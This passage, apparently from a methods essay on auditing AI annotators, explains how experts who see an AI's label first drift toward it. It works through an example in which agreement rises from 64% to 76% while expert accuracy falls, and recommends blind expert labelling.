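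Philipp Tschandl and colleagues found something similar for skin cancer in *Human–Computer Collaboration for Skin Cancer Recognition* (2020). Good AI support made clinicians more accurate, but faulty support could mislead them at every level of experience, including experts. Neither study asked experts to choose between two written answers, but an expert who is unsure which answer is better seems just as likely to rely on a verdict already on the screen.

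Even a modest influence from the annotator's verdict would distort an audit. In the example from the section on measurement, the annotator is right 70% of the time, the expert is right 85% of the time, and they agree on 64% of pairs. If the expert sees the annotator's verdict first and accepts it on a third of the pairs without judging them independently, agreement rises to 76%, although the annotator is no better. The expert's accuracy falls to 80%.

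For an audit, experts should therefore label the pairs without seeing the AI's labels. For training labels, they could record their own choice first, then see the AI's and reconsider if the two differ. This saves less time than correcting pre-filled labels, but the comparison can reveal an expert's mistake, and the developer keeps an independent record of the expert's first judgement.
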